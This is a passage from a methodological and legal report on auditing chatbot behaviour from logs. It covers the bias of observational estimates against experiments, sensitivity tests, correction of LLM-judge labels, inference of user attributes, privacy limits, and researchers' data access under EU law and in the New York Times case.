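Careful adjustment failed on the Windows feature's other outcome, a yes-or-no measure that the feature was designed to change. The best observational estimate was a 54% fall in its probability, while the fall in the experiment was 43%. All five methods produced estimates close to the raw difference. They adjusted for recorded characteristics that Microsoft's product team uses in many analyses, but these probably missed whatever made people who wanted this feature different.

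The observational estimates did rank groups of devices, defined by use and hardware, in the same order as the experiment did. The estimated falls ranged from 41 to 56 percentage points, compared with 23 to 46 in the experiment. An auditor could therefore have identified the most affected devices but would have understated how much the effect varied between groups.

### Why the wrong estimate passed a sensitivity test

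Young and Dillon also tested how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. Rosenbaum's Γ limits only a confounder's influence on treatment, whereas their omitted-variable bound also limits its influence on the outcome:

|bias| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y grows with the share of the outcome's unexplained variation that the confounder would account for, and C_D grows with how much the confounder would improve predictions of treatment. The correlation ρ measures how closely the confounder's influence on the outcome matches its influence on treatment, and S converts the result into the outcome's units.

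With ρ set at 0.5, a confounder that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could have reduced the general-performance effect to zero. To do the same for the targeted outcome, it would have needed to explain 74.8%. The targeted estimate was wrong by 11 points, yet it looked far more robust than the general-performance estimate, which matched the experiment.

This happened because the test checks whether confounding could account for the whole effect. The feature's effect on general performance was only about 0.03 standard deviations, so a small bias could erase it, while its effect on the targeted outcome was so large that even a serious error left it far from zero. The bound is proportional to C_Y × C_D, so moving the estimate from 54% to 43% requires only about a fifth of the product needed to move it to zero.

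Testing against 43% might not have revealed the error either. Young and Dillon based their plausible strength for a hidden confounder on total device use, the strongest recorded confounder for general performance. A hidden confounder that strong would have shifted the targeted estimate by only about 1 point, roughly a tenth of the actual error. Recorded variables that barely predict the outcome are a poor guide to what is missing. Among devices with the feature, the model ranked a random pair correctly on the targeted outcome 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

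A high robustness value supports a claim that an effect exists and has a particular direction. If an auditor estimates that refusals reduce return visits by 20 points, a high value may make it hard to believe that refusals have no effect, but it doesn't show whether the loss is 20 points or 10. Young and Dillon recommend also checking how well the models predict the outcome and testing the estimate against values that would change a decision, such as the cost of the treatment.

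### Advertising on Facebook

Adjustment did much worse in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), which analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. Each experiment withheld an advertiser's campaign from a random control group. Other users were eligible to see the ads, but whether they did depended on their visits to Facebook and on automated auctions for ad space.

To imitate an audit without an experiment, Gordon and colleagues left out the control group and compared eligible people who saw an ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, past dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's predictions of how people would respond. The table shows the median percentage increase in each outcome among people who saw the ads.

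| Type of outcome | Experiment | Doubly robust estimate | Propensity-score estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Many experiments tracked several outcomes, giving 1,673 comparisons. The doubly robust estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 75% of them, and the propensity-score estimate in 89%. About four-fifths of the time, the doubly robust estimate was closer to the experimental estimate than the unadjusted one was. But it removed at least 80% of the unadjusted estimate's error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome.

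Errors were smaller for campaigns that sought new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when more of the eligible people never saw the ad, which left a larger comparison group, but they remained large in both cases.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors in adjusted estimates more to the data than to the models. Facebook's system chooses ads using details of each auction, such as rival bids and its latest predictions about the user, and platforms typically don't keep these for later analysis. A chatbot log would have the same gap if it omitted the memory or the router's inputs, but not if it recorded every complete input.

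*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found similar problems in 15 Facebook experiments from 2015. In half of them, estimates of the percentage increase in purchases were off by a factor of three whichever method the researchers used. The researchers also simulated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain each error. In some experiments, it needed more explanatory power than all the recorded features combined, so a sensitivity test based on the strongest recorded feature would have greatly understated the possible error.

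*Close Enough?*, the larger study, discloses in its published version that all three of its authors worked for Facebook or its parent company, Meta. Facebook offers advertisers free experiments, so it may benefit from the conclusion that experiments are necessary, but the finding that ads achieve less than they appear to is unflattering to the company.

### Which recorded features help

*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) reports adjusted estimates much closer to the results of an experiment on the same platform. The study measured whether seeing a friend share a link makes a person share it too. In the experiment, Facebook randomly hid some friends' posts from some users. People shared 0.130% of the links they saw a friend share and 0.019% of those in hidden posts, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

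Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million cases in which people were unexposed for reasons other than random assignment, and adjusted for different sets of features.

| Features used for adjustment | Estimated increase in sharing |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times |
| Age and gender | about 22 times |
| Demographics and general Facebook activity | 20.0 times |
| Past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 13.1 times |
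| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times |
| All 3,719 features | 7.4 times |
| Experiment | 6.8 times |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how many links from the same website the person had shared in the previous six months. For a study of whether refusals make chatbot users leave, the equivalent would be how often each person had continued similar conversations before. Measuring that requires a user identifier, and the history doesn't exist for new users or new products. More than half of the exposures in the Facebook data came from the most popular 10% of websites, where useful histories are most common.

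The Facebook advertising studies also adjusted for past behaviour, so having such records doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from the size of the effect. Even with all the features, Eckles and Bakshy's model underestimated by 9% how often people would have shared a link without seeing a friend share it. That error matters little when exposure multiplies sharing almost sevenfold, but it would make a true 5% increase in purchases look like a 15% increase.

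The size of an error also depends on whether the auditor expresses the effect as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. The unadjusted comparison overstated the ratio by 320% but the difference by only 13% (0.126 percentage points, compared with 0.111 in the experiment).

### When users choose their model

Chatbot logs raise a similar problem when people choose which model to use. Someone who likes short answers may choose a terse model and rate it highly, so its average rating partly reflects who uses it. Jin and Syrgkanis study how to estimate a model's effect on its users' ratings in this situation. Their causal graph includes these links:

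U → A and U → Y

A → M → Y

U is the user's hidden state, such as a preference for brevity. A is the chosen model, M is its output, and Y is the rating. X is the recorded context, which the model receives as input. U confounds the comparison, but no arrow runs from U to M because the model is stateless.

Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with replay and a small experiment. They make five assumptions:

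- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay gives the same distribution of outputs as real use, and the experiment's ratings cover that range of outputs.
- The same user would give the same output the same rating, on average, in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
- Given the context and the model, the output is unrelated to the user's hidden state.
- The experiment's contexts represent the ones the auditor cares about.

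Let r(x, m) be the average rating that people in the experiment give output m in context x. The theorem states that the value of model a in that context is the average of r over replayed outputs:

Value of model a in context x = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on x

Suppose half of users like brevity and half like detail. Model 1 gives a brief reply 80% of the time and model 2 gives one 20% of the time.

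| Average rating | Brief reply | Detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like brevity | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Users who like detail | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Everyone in the experiment | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If everyone picks the model that suits them, model 1 averages 0.82 in the log and model 2 averages 0.78. In the experiment's ratings, the average over all users is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62 for model 1 and 0.68 for model 2, so the log averages put the models in the wrong order.

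This calculation doesn't use the log, however large it is. The log can only make the estimates more precise, for example by helping an auditor learn which features of a reply predict ratings. Replay isn't necessary either, because the theorem covers only models included in the experiment, and random assignment already lets an auditor compare their average ratings directly. But with replay, an auditor can also use ratings of one model's outputs to help score another's. Since long replies seldom repeat exactly, the auditor would in practice need a fitted model to predict ratings for new ones.

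Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the three sources. For summarisation, they used 48 news articles and 20 models, with one stored summary of each article from each model. They had a language model score the summaries for qualities such as faithfulness and clarity. They simulated a confounded log, a randomised experiment and users with different priorities. They measured regret, meaning how much worse the recommended model was than the best one for each article, on a scale from 0 to 1.

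With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, combining the two gave an average regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128 for the combination. Using the log alone also gave 0.0128, so the simulated confounding probably distorted recommendations little in this test.

The coding test used stored patches for real software bugs. The reward depended on whether a patch fixed the bug and on features such as its size and focus. One method learned a compact description of patches from the log, then used the experiment to predict rewards from that description. It did well when the reward mostly reflected the patch's form, but did worse than methods that used the logged ratings directly when the reward mostly reflected whether the patch worked. The learned description explained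 35% of the variation in the reward when fixing the bug carried no weight and only 8% when it carried full weight.

Both tests drew their logs and experiments from the same stored outputs. They compare estimation methods but don't test whether the five assumptions hold on a real platform.

The theorem fails for conversations with several turns because the user's later messages depend on the hidden state and affect the output. The finished conversation therefore contains information about the user, and its average rating no longer measures how people in general would judge it. Random assignment would still allow a direct comparison of the models' average ratings, because it ensures that each model's users start out comparable.

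### Negative controls and placebo tests

Without an experiment, an auditor can look for confounding with a negative control outcome, something the treatment can't affect but hidden confounders probably do. *The Illusion of Intervention* uses fixed traits such as race to check simulated users. For real users, behaviour before the treatment is often a better negative control.

Suppose an adjusted estimate suggests that a refusal makes people 8 percentage points less likely to return the following week. The auditor repeats the analysis with activity in the week before the refusal as the outcome and finds a gap of 3 points in the same direction. Since the refusal can't have affected the past, the groups still differ after adjustment. Subtracting this gap gives an effect of −5 points, which is correct only if the remaining difference between the groups affects both weeks equally.

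A negative control must be closely related to the missing confounder. A refusal can't affect whether someone's account number is odd or even, but the number is also unrelated to patience or intent, so finding no difference wouldn't be evidence against confounding. Past activity better reflects how committed someone is to the service, though it may miss a temporary reason for leaving, such as a deadline.

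For an outcome with several categories, *The Illusion of Intervention* measures the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' shares. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% in one group and 40%, 35% and 25% in the other, the distance is 0.10. Chance alone makes it greater than zero in small samples, so an auditor should compare it with the distances obtained by randomly shuffling the treatment labels.

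A placebo test checks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Young and Dillon compared about 424,000 devices without the feature in the experiment with a similar number without it in the opt-in sample. After adjustment, they found no significant difference in either outcome. The estimate for the targeted outcome was still wrong, because people who opted in differed from people who didn't. The test couldn't detect that bias because it included only devices without the feature.

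### Outcomes labelled by a language model

Even a randomised comparison can give the wrong answer if the outcome labels contain errors. Auditors often use a language model to label refusals, harm or quality, and changing the classifier altered some of the refusal estimates in Kireyev's study. (A wrong guess about a user's age or gender is a separate problem, because it affects the treatment instead of the outcome.)

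Let p be the true refusal rate, s the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals. Then:

Labelled refusal rate = f + (s − f)p

If the judge catches the same share of refusals (s) and wrongly flags the same share of other replies (f) in both groups, the gap in its labels equals the true gap multiplied by s − f. For example, if s is 85% and f is 5%, true refusal rates of 10% and 20% become 13% and 21%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 8 points. For a numerical rating, errors unrelated to the treatment or the true score add noise but don't shrink the average difference.

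Labelling errors can create a false effect if they differ between treatment groups. Suppose the behaviour being measured occurs in 10% of replies in both groups, and the judge catches 85% of those cases. If it also wrongly flags 10% of ordinary replies in group B and 5% in group A, the labelled rates are 17.5% and 13%, a false gap of 4.5 points. Jin and Syrgkanis cite evidence that model judges give higher scores to longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. An update that only made replies longer could therefore appear to improve them.

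A small human-labelled sample can correct these errors. One method estimates s and f separately for each group and reverses the formula:

p = (labelled rate − f) / (s − f)

For group B, this gives (0.175 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 10%. The method becomes unstable when s and f are close together, because it then divides by a small number.

A simpler method adds the judge's average error, measured in a random human-labelled sample from each group, to its average over the whole log:

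Corrected rate = average judge label in the log + average (human label − judge label) in the sample

Suppose people check 400 replies from each group. They count 30 fewer refusals than the judge in group B, a correction of −7.5 points, and 12 fewer in group A, a correction of −3 points. Both corrected rates are 10%. The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the human labels are right and the samples are random. The labellers should not know which group a reply belongs to.

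The corrected gap would still have a standard error of about 2.0 points, almost the same as the 2.1 points from the 800 human labels alone, because a judge this inaccurate adds hardly any information by labelling the rest of the log. A judge that mislabelled only 2% of replies would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

If auditors want people to check more of the doubtful cases, they can choose replies with unequal but known probabilities. Let Ŷᵢ be the judge's label for reply i, Yᵢ the human label, πᵢ the probability of choosing the reply for human review, and Rᵢ equal to 1 if a person checked it and 0 otherwise. The corrected outcome is:

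Corrected outcome = Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

An auditor can use this in place of the outcome in a weighted or doubly robust estimate. It corrects the labels on average, but any confounding in the comparison remains.

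## Privacy limits on attributes, identifiers and access

To test whether a chatbot treats groups of users unequally, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each group. Studying how people react to the chatbot over time also requires knowing which conversations came from the same person. Privacy law and good practice require operators to keep as little of this information as they can. WildChat, for example, has no ages, genders or accounts, so an auditor has to guess users' ages and genders and approximate which conversations belong to the same person.

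### Guessing the missing attribute

US lenders may not collect race or ethnicity from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although discrimination in such lending is illegal. Analysts often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and places of residence:

Pr(group | surname, place) ∝ Pr(group | surname) × Pr(place | group)

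Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and members of B are twice as likely as members of A to live in a certain district. Someone with that surname in that district then has odds of 0.4 × 2 to 0.6 × 1 of belonging to B, which is a probability of 57%. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) note in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that a US regulator used this method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

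Chat logs rarely contain surnames and addresses, but a language model can guess the writer's attributes from the text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 people in the United States short texts that each allowed a model to infer one attribute, such as age, income or place of birth. The participants did little better than chance at recognising which attribute a text revealed, and their rewrites hid it only 28% of the time.

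These texts were synthetic, and their creators chose attributes that models could reliably infer. Attributes are probably harder to infer from real conversations. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, a large model did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of seven traits. Wang and colleagues point out that existing collections of real chats lack users' true attributes, so an auditor can't check whether a model's guesses are right.

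Wrong guesses distort the results even when they are random. Suppose a log has equal numbers of dialect speakers and other users, and the model refuses 20% of requests from the first group and 10% from the second. A classifier labels 80% of each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to refusals. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

Refused among those labelled dialect speakers = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

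Refused among those labelled others = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 6. The distortion is worse when the group is small. If only 10% of users speak the dialect, most users whom the classifier labels as dialect speakers don't speak it, and the gap appears as 2.8 points. An auditor who knows the classifier's accuracy and the size of each group can correct for this shrinkage.

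When the errors are related to refusals, the bias can be in either direction. Suppose the classifier correctly labels only half of 1,000 dialect speakers but all 1,000 other users. The true refusal rates are still 20% and 10%.

| Refused: dialect speakers found | Refused: dialect speakers missed | Refused: everyone labelled "other" | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 13.3% | +6.7 |
| 30% | 10% | 10.0% | +20.0 |
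| 10% | 30% | 16.7% | −6.7 |

The second row could arise if heavy dialect makes the speaker easier to classify and also triggers refusals. The third could arise if the classifier relies on mentions of food and family, which tend to come up in harmless conversations. The classifier is 75% accurate in every row, so the auditor can't infer even the direction of the bias from accuracy alone.

An auditor can sometimes do better by using the classifier's probabilities as weights instead of turning them into labels. In the second row, 500 users are certainly dialect speakers, and each of the other 1,500 has a one-in-three chance of being one. The 500 received 150 refusals, and the 1,500 also received 150. Assigning a third of the second group's refusals to dialect speakers gives 150 + 50 = 200 refusals among 1,000 people, the correct 20%.

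This works if, among users with the same recorded features, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when the features are surnames and locations, which leave out most of what matters to a lender. The assumption is more plausible for a stateless language model, whose replies depend only on its input. But the classifier must use the whole input, and its probabilities must be right for each kind of text. In the third row, the model treats dialect speakers differently from other users whom the classifier can't distinguish from them, so it must be responding to something the classifier ignores. Weighting then gives a gap of −3.3 points, still in the wrong direction.

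### Bounds on the gap

Without that assumption, an auditor can usually narrow the gap only to a range. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two datasets, one linking proxies such as location to decisions and the other linking the same proxies to group membership. Among people with the same proxy value, let p be the share who belong to the group and q the share whom the system refuses. The share who are both in the group and refused must satisfy:

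max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ Pr(in the group and refused) ≤ min(p, q)

Suppose two districts have 1,000 users each. Dialect speakers make up 80% of the first district and 20% of the second, and the model refuses 180 people in the first and 120 in the second. All 300 refused users could be dialect speakers, or none of them could be, so the refusal rate for dialect speakers minus the rate for other users could be anywhere from −30 to +30 percentage points. If the shares were 95% and 5%, with 195 and 105 refusals, the range would be −1 to +19. A true gap of 10 points fits both cases, but even in the second, where district is a much better proxy for dialect, the data don't quite establish which group the model refuses more often.

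Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. The applicants had reported their race, so the true racial gap in lenders' approvals was known. Every estimated range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. The data had no surnames, so the test didn't cover BISG itself.

The range also narrows when the proxies predict the outcome well. If a chatbot refuses almost every request of one kind and almost none of another, the auditor mainly needs to know how many requests of each kind came from each group. Llama-2-13b-chat's predictable refusals, which made matching fail in Kireyev's study, would therefore help narrow the range.

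### Hashed addresses as users

Operators often replace an internet address with a hash, a string that is always the same for the same address but doesn't display it. An auditor can then link conversations from the same address, but can't reliably tell which came from the same person, because someone who uses a chatbot at home and on a phone may have several addresses, and everyone in an office may share one.

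Hicke and Tomlinson used hashed IP addresses to follow individual users in WildChat-4.8M. They excluded addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations, because these probably belonged to shared networks. The filter removed 3,099 addresses (about 0.2%) but 677,000 conversations (about 21%). It may also have removed some genuine heavy users and people who write in four or more languages, which would matter in an audit of language.

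The remaining 2,522,330 conversations came from 1,830,631 addresses, an average of 1.4 each. Most addresses therefore provide little or no data for comparing the same user at different times.

Splitting one person across several addresses makes estimates look too precise. Suppose each user has ten conversations, and the correlation between outcomes in the same user's conversations is 0.2. With m conversations per user and correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by:

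1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correct variance multiplier is 2.8. If the log splits each user into five addresses with two conversations each, the auditor will calculate about 1.2, and the reported standard error will be a third too small. Merging several people into one address does less harm to clustering, where it mostly reduces precision. But it invalidates within-user comparisons, because what looks like one user before and after a refusal may be two colleagues.

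Changes of address can also make the system appear to affect users when it doesn't. Suppose half of all users return the next week, whether or not the model refused them. If 10% of returning users have a new address after an answer but 30% do after a refusal, perhaps because they switched networks to try again, the log will show return rates of 45% after an answer and 35% after a refusal. The auditor would wrongly estimate that refusals lower the return rate by 10 percentage points.

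Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Bing Copilot, where Microsoft identified users by logins and cookies. People who were active on many days differed clearly from occasional users in Copilot but much less in WildChat, possibly in part because WildChat's identifiers are imprecise.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Even a table of counts can reveal something about a person if someone compares the tables from before and after that person's data entered the log. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to whatever the operator releases. Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in one person's data, M the procedure that produces the release, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if:

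Pr(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including a person's data can't make any result more than about 10.5% more likely. For a count to which each person adds at most one, the standard method adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14.

The table shows what this noise does to a refusal rate of 2% when the operator adds it to the number of refusals.

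| Conversations in the group | Refusals | Error from privacy noise, points | Ordinary sampling error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.044 |

Noise added to protect privacy barely affects estimates for English speakers in a large log, but it can completely obscure estimates for a small language group. Auditors looking for unequal treatment are often most interested in the small groups.

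If one person may contribute ten conversations, the operator has to add ten times as much noise to protect that person. It can cap each person's contribution instead, but only if it can tell which conversations came from the same person. This requires user identifiers, which operators may have removed to protect privacy.

Repeated releases also use up a privacy budget. With a total ε of 1, an operator can release ten results about the same people at 0.1 each. Balance checks, placebo tests and estimates at false cutoffs all use some of this budget, so an auditor has to decide in advance which of them are worth including.

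Weighted estimates are harder to make private because a single conversation can strongly influence them. In an estimate of the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), an untreated conversation with a propensity score of 0.9 has a weight of 9, and the noise added for privacy must be large enough to conceal it. Capping the weights reduces the noise needed but can introduce bias. In 2022, Fengshi Niu and colleagues tested differentially private methods for estimating how treatment effects vary between people. Most of the lost accuracy came from extra variance rather than bias, and methods that fit several models in sequence lost more than simpler ones. To preserve privacy, an auditor with a modest sample may therefore have to use a simpler method that gives less protection against a badly specified model.

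### What summaries leave out

Anthropic's Clio uses a Claude model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title and description. It discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the descriptions for remaining private information. Analysts see the descriptions and aggregate figures, such as the number of conversations in each group. These steps reduce the risk of exposing someone but don't provide the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. In 2025, Google researchers proposed Urania, a similar system with that guarantee.

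Outsiders who receive only group summaries can't match individual conversations, replay prompts, compare the same user over time or cluster standard errors by user. They also can't use regression discontinuity, because it requires exact scores near the cutoff.

Auditors who have only group averages can still compare trends in refusal rates before and after an update, provided the operator uses the same groups in both periods. If the system regroups conversations each month, a group called "medical questions" may contain different kinds of requests from one month to the next. Some instrumental variables methods, such as Peysakhovich and Eckles' method of combining many A/B tests, also work with averages.

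The operator also has to release figures for the right combinations of variables. Suppose a summary shows that 40% of a group's conversations are in language B and that the model refused 10% of the group's conversations overall. The refusal rate for B could then be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Kallus and colleagues describe the same problem. The operator could solve it by reporting refusals for each language.

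### Sensitive data in European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing sensitive data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and some research. Age, gender and language are not on the list, so an auditor can study them under the GDPR's ordinary rules, though a dialect may reveal ethnic origin. The prohibition also applies to guessing a listed attribute, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it covers data, such as a partner's name, that reveal sensitive information indirectly.

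Article 10(5) of the original EU AI Act contains an exception that allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards, so an outside auditor can't get a copy just by asking. The exception doesn't cover many general chatbots and recommenders, because they fall outside the high-risk category.

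In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models as part of the Digital Omnibus amendments. *European Digital Compliance* (2026), an August review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the omnibus as finalised. Operators of ordinary chatbots should therefore work from the amended Act, since the proposal would have changed both who could use the permission and how necessary the data had to be.

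Privacy rules can also remove the data that a particular study design needs. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms against permanently storing a user's age or age range solely because of the duty to protect minors. Without those records, auditors would find it hard to study afterwards what changes at age 18. The EDPB also advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has chosen a feed that doesn't use profiling. An auditor comparing these users with those who kept the personalised feed would then have little recent history to adjust for.

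### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to fundamental rights. Article 40(12) covers data already public on the service. Most chatbot conversations are private, so a researcher auditing a chatbot's refusals would need to request data under Article 40(4).

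The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It is unclear whether the rules also cover ordinary chat. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat may qualify as one. Until regulators decide, an auditor has a stronger claim to data on how ChatGPT selects its sources than on how it answers questions about medicines.

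*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller on the demanding application process. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests and show that they can't get the data publicly. They also need a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and strict security standards. They must apply separately for each platform, and the Irish regulator decides most applications. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU.

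According to Weller, regulators had not approved any application for non-public data by mid-September 2026. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. These accounts conflict unless AlgorithmWatch had only applied for access, but in either case such access is rare.

Even a successful applicant may not get the records that a causal study needs. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that because the law never defines "data", platforms can interpret it as predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised figures. Such figures would rule out the same study designs as Clio's summaries. During consultation on the rules, researchers asked for data about platforms' own A/B tests, which Bruns notes they run all the time. Access to those tests could be more useful than a large raw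 log, because auditors could use the random assignment instead of adjusting for confounders.

The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaching these duties (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). In Britain, an independent taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, 2026).

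### ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

A court can order disclosures that researchers have no right to demand. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduces their articles. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations and produce only the relevant ones, but in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect users' privacy.

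The publishers originally asked for 120 million conversations, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). They say heavy redactions spoiled the sample, and that OpenAI already had about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used internally to look for infringement. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its search tools. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

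A random sample of conversations suits the publishers, who want to know how often the system produces a certain kind of output. It would be much less useful for studying how the system affects its users. If a sample includes one conversation in 1,000, someone with 200 conversations has less than a 2% chance of appearing in it more than once.

### Consent and re-identification

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, but ChatGPT's users did not choose to be in the court's sample. People mentioned in the conversations have no say in either case. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation, for example, may be sharing another person's name and address. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation requests they examined in real chatbot conversations.

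Removing names doesn't make a log anonymous. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches from some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified one woman from her searches about her town and people with her surname. They could do this because a single number linked her searches, and an auditor needs the same kind of link to cluster by user. Hashing IP addresses also gives limited protection. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone who knows the hashing method can try them all, unless the operator has mixed in a secret value.

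Platforms have used such risks to argue against access, saying that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. According to Bruns, the same platforms regularly sell these data. The risks are real, but refusing access leaves the operator as the only party able to check whether its system treats users unequally.

As a compromise, the operator can run the auditor's code on the full log in a secure environment and release only the estimates. The auditor can then use linked histories and sensitive attributes without taking a copy. The audit still depends on the operator supplying a complete log, which the publishers accuse OpenAI of failing to do. Auditors could partly check whether the log is complete by asking volunteers to request their own records under data protection law, then testing whether those conversations appear in the log.
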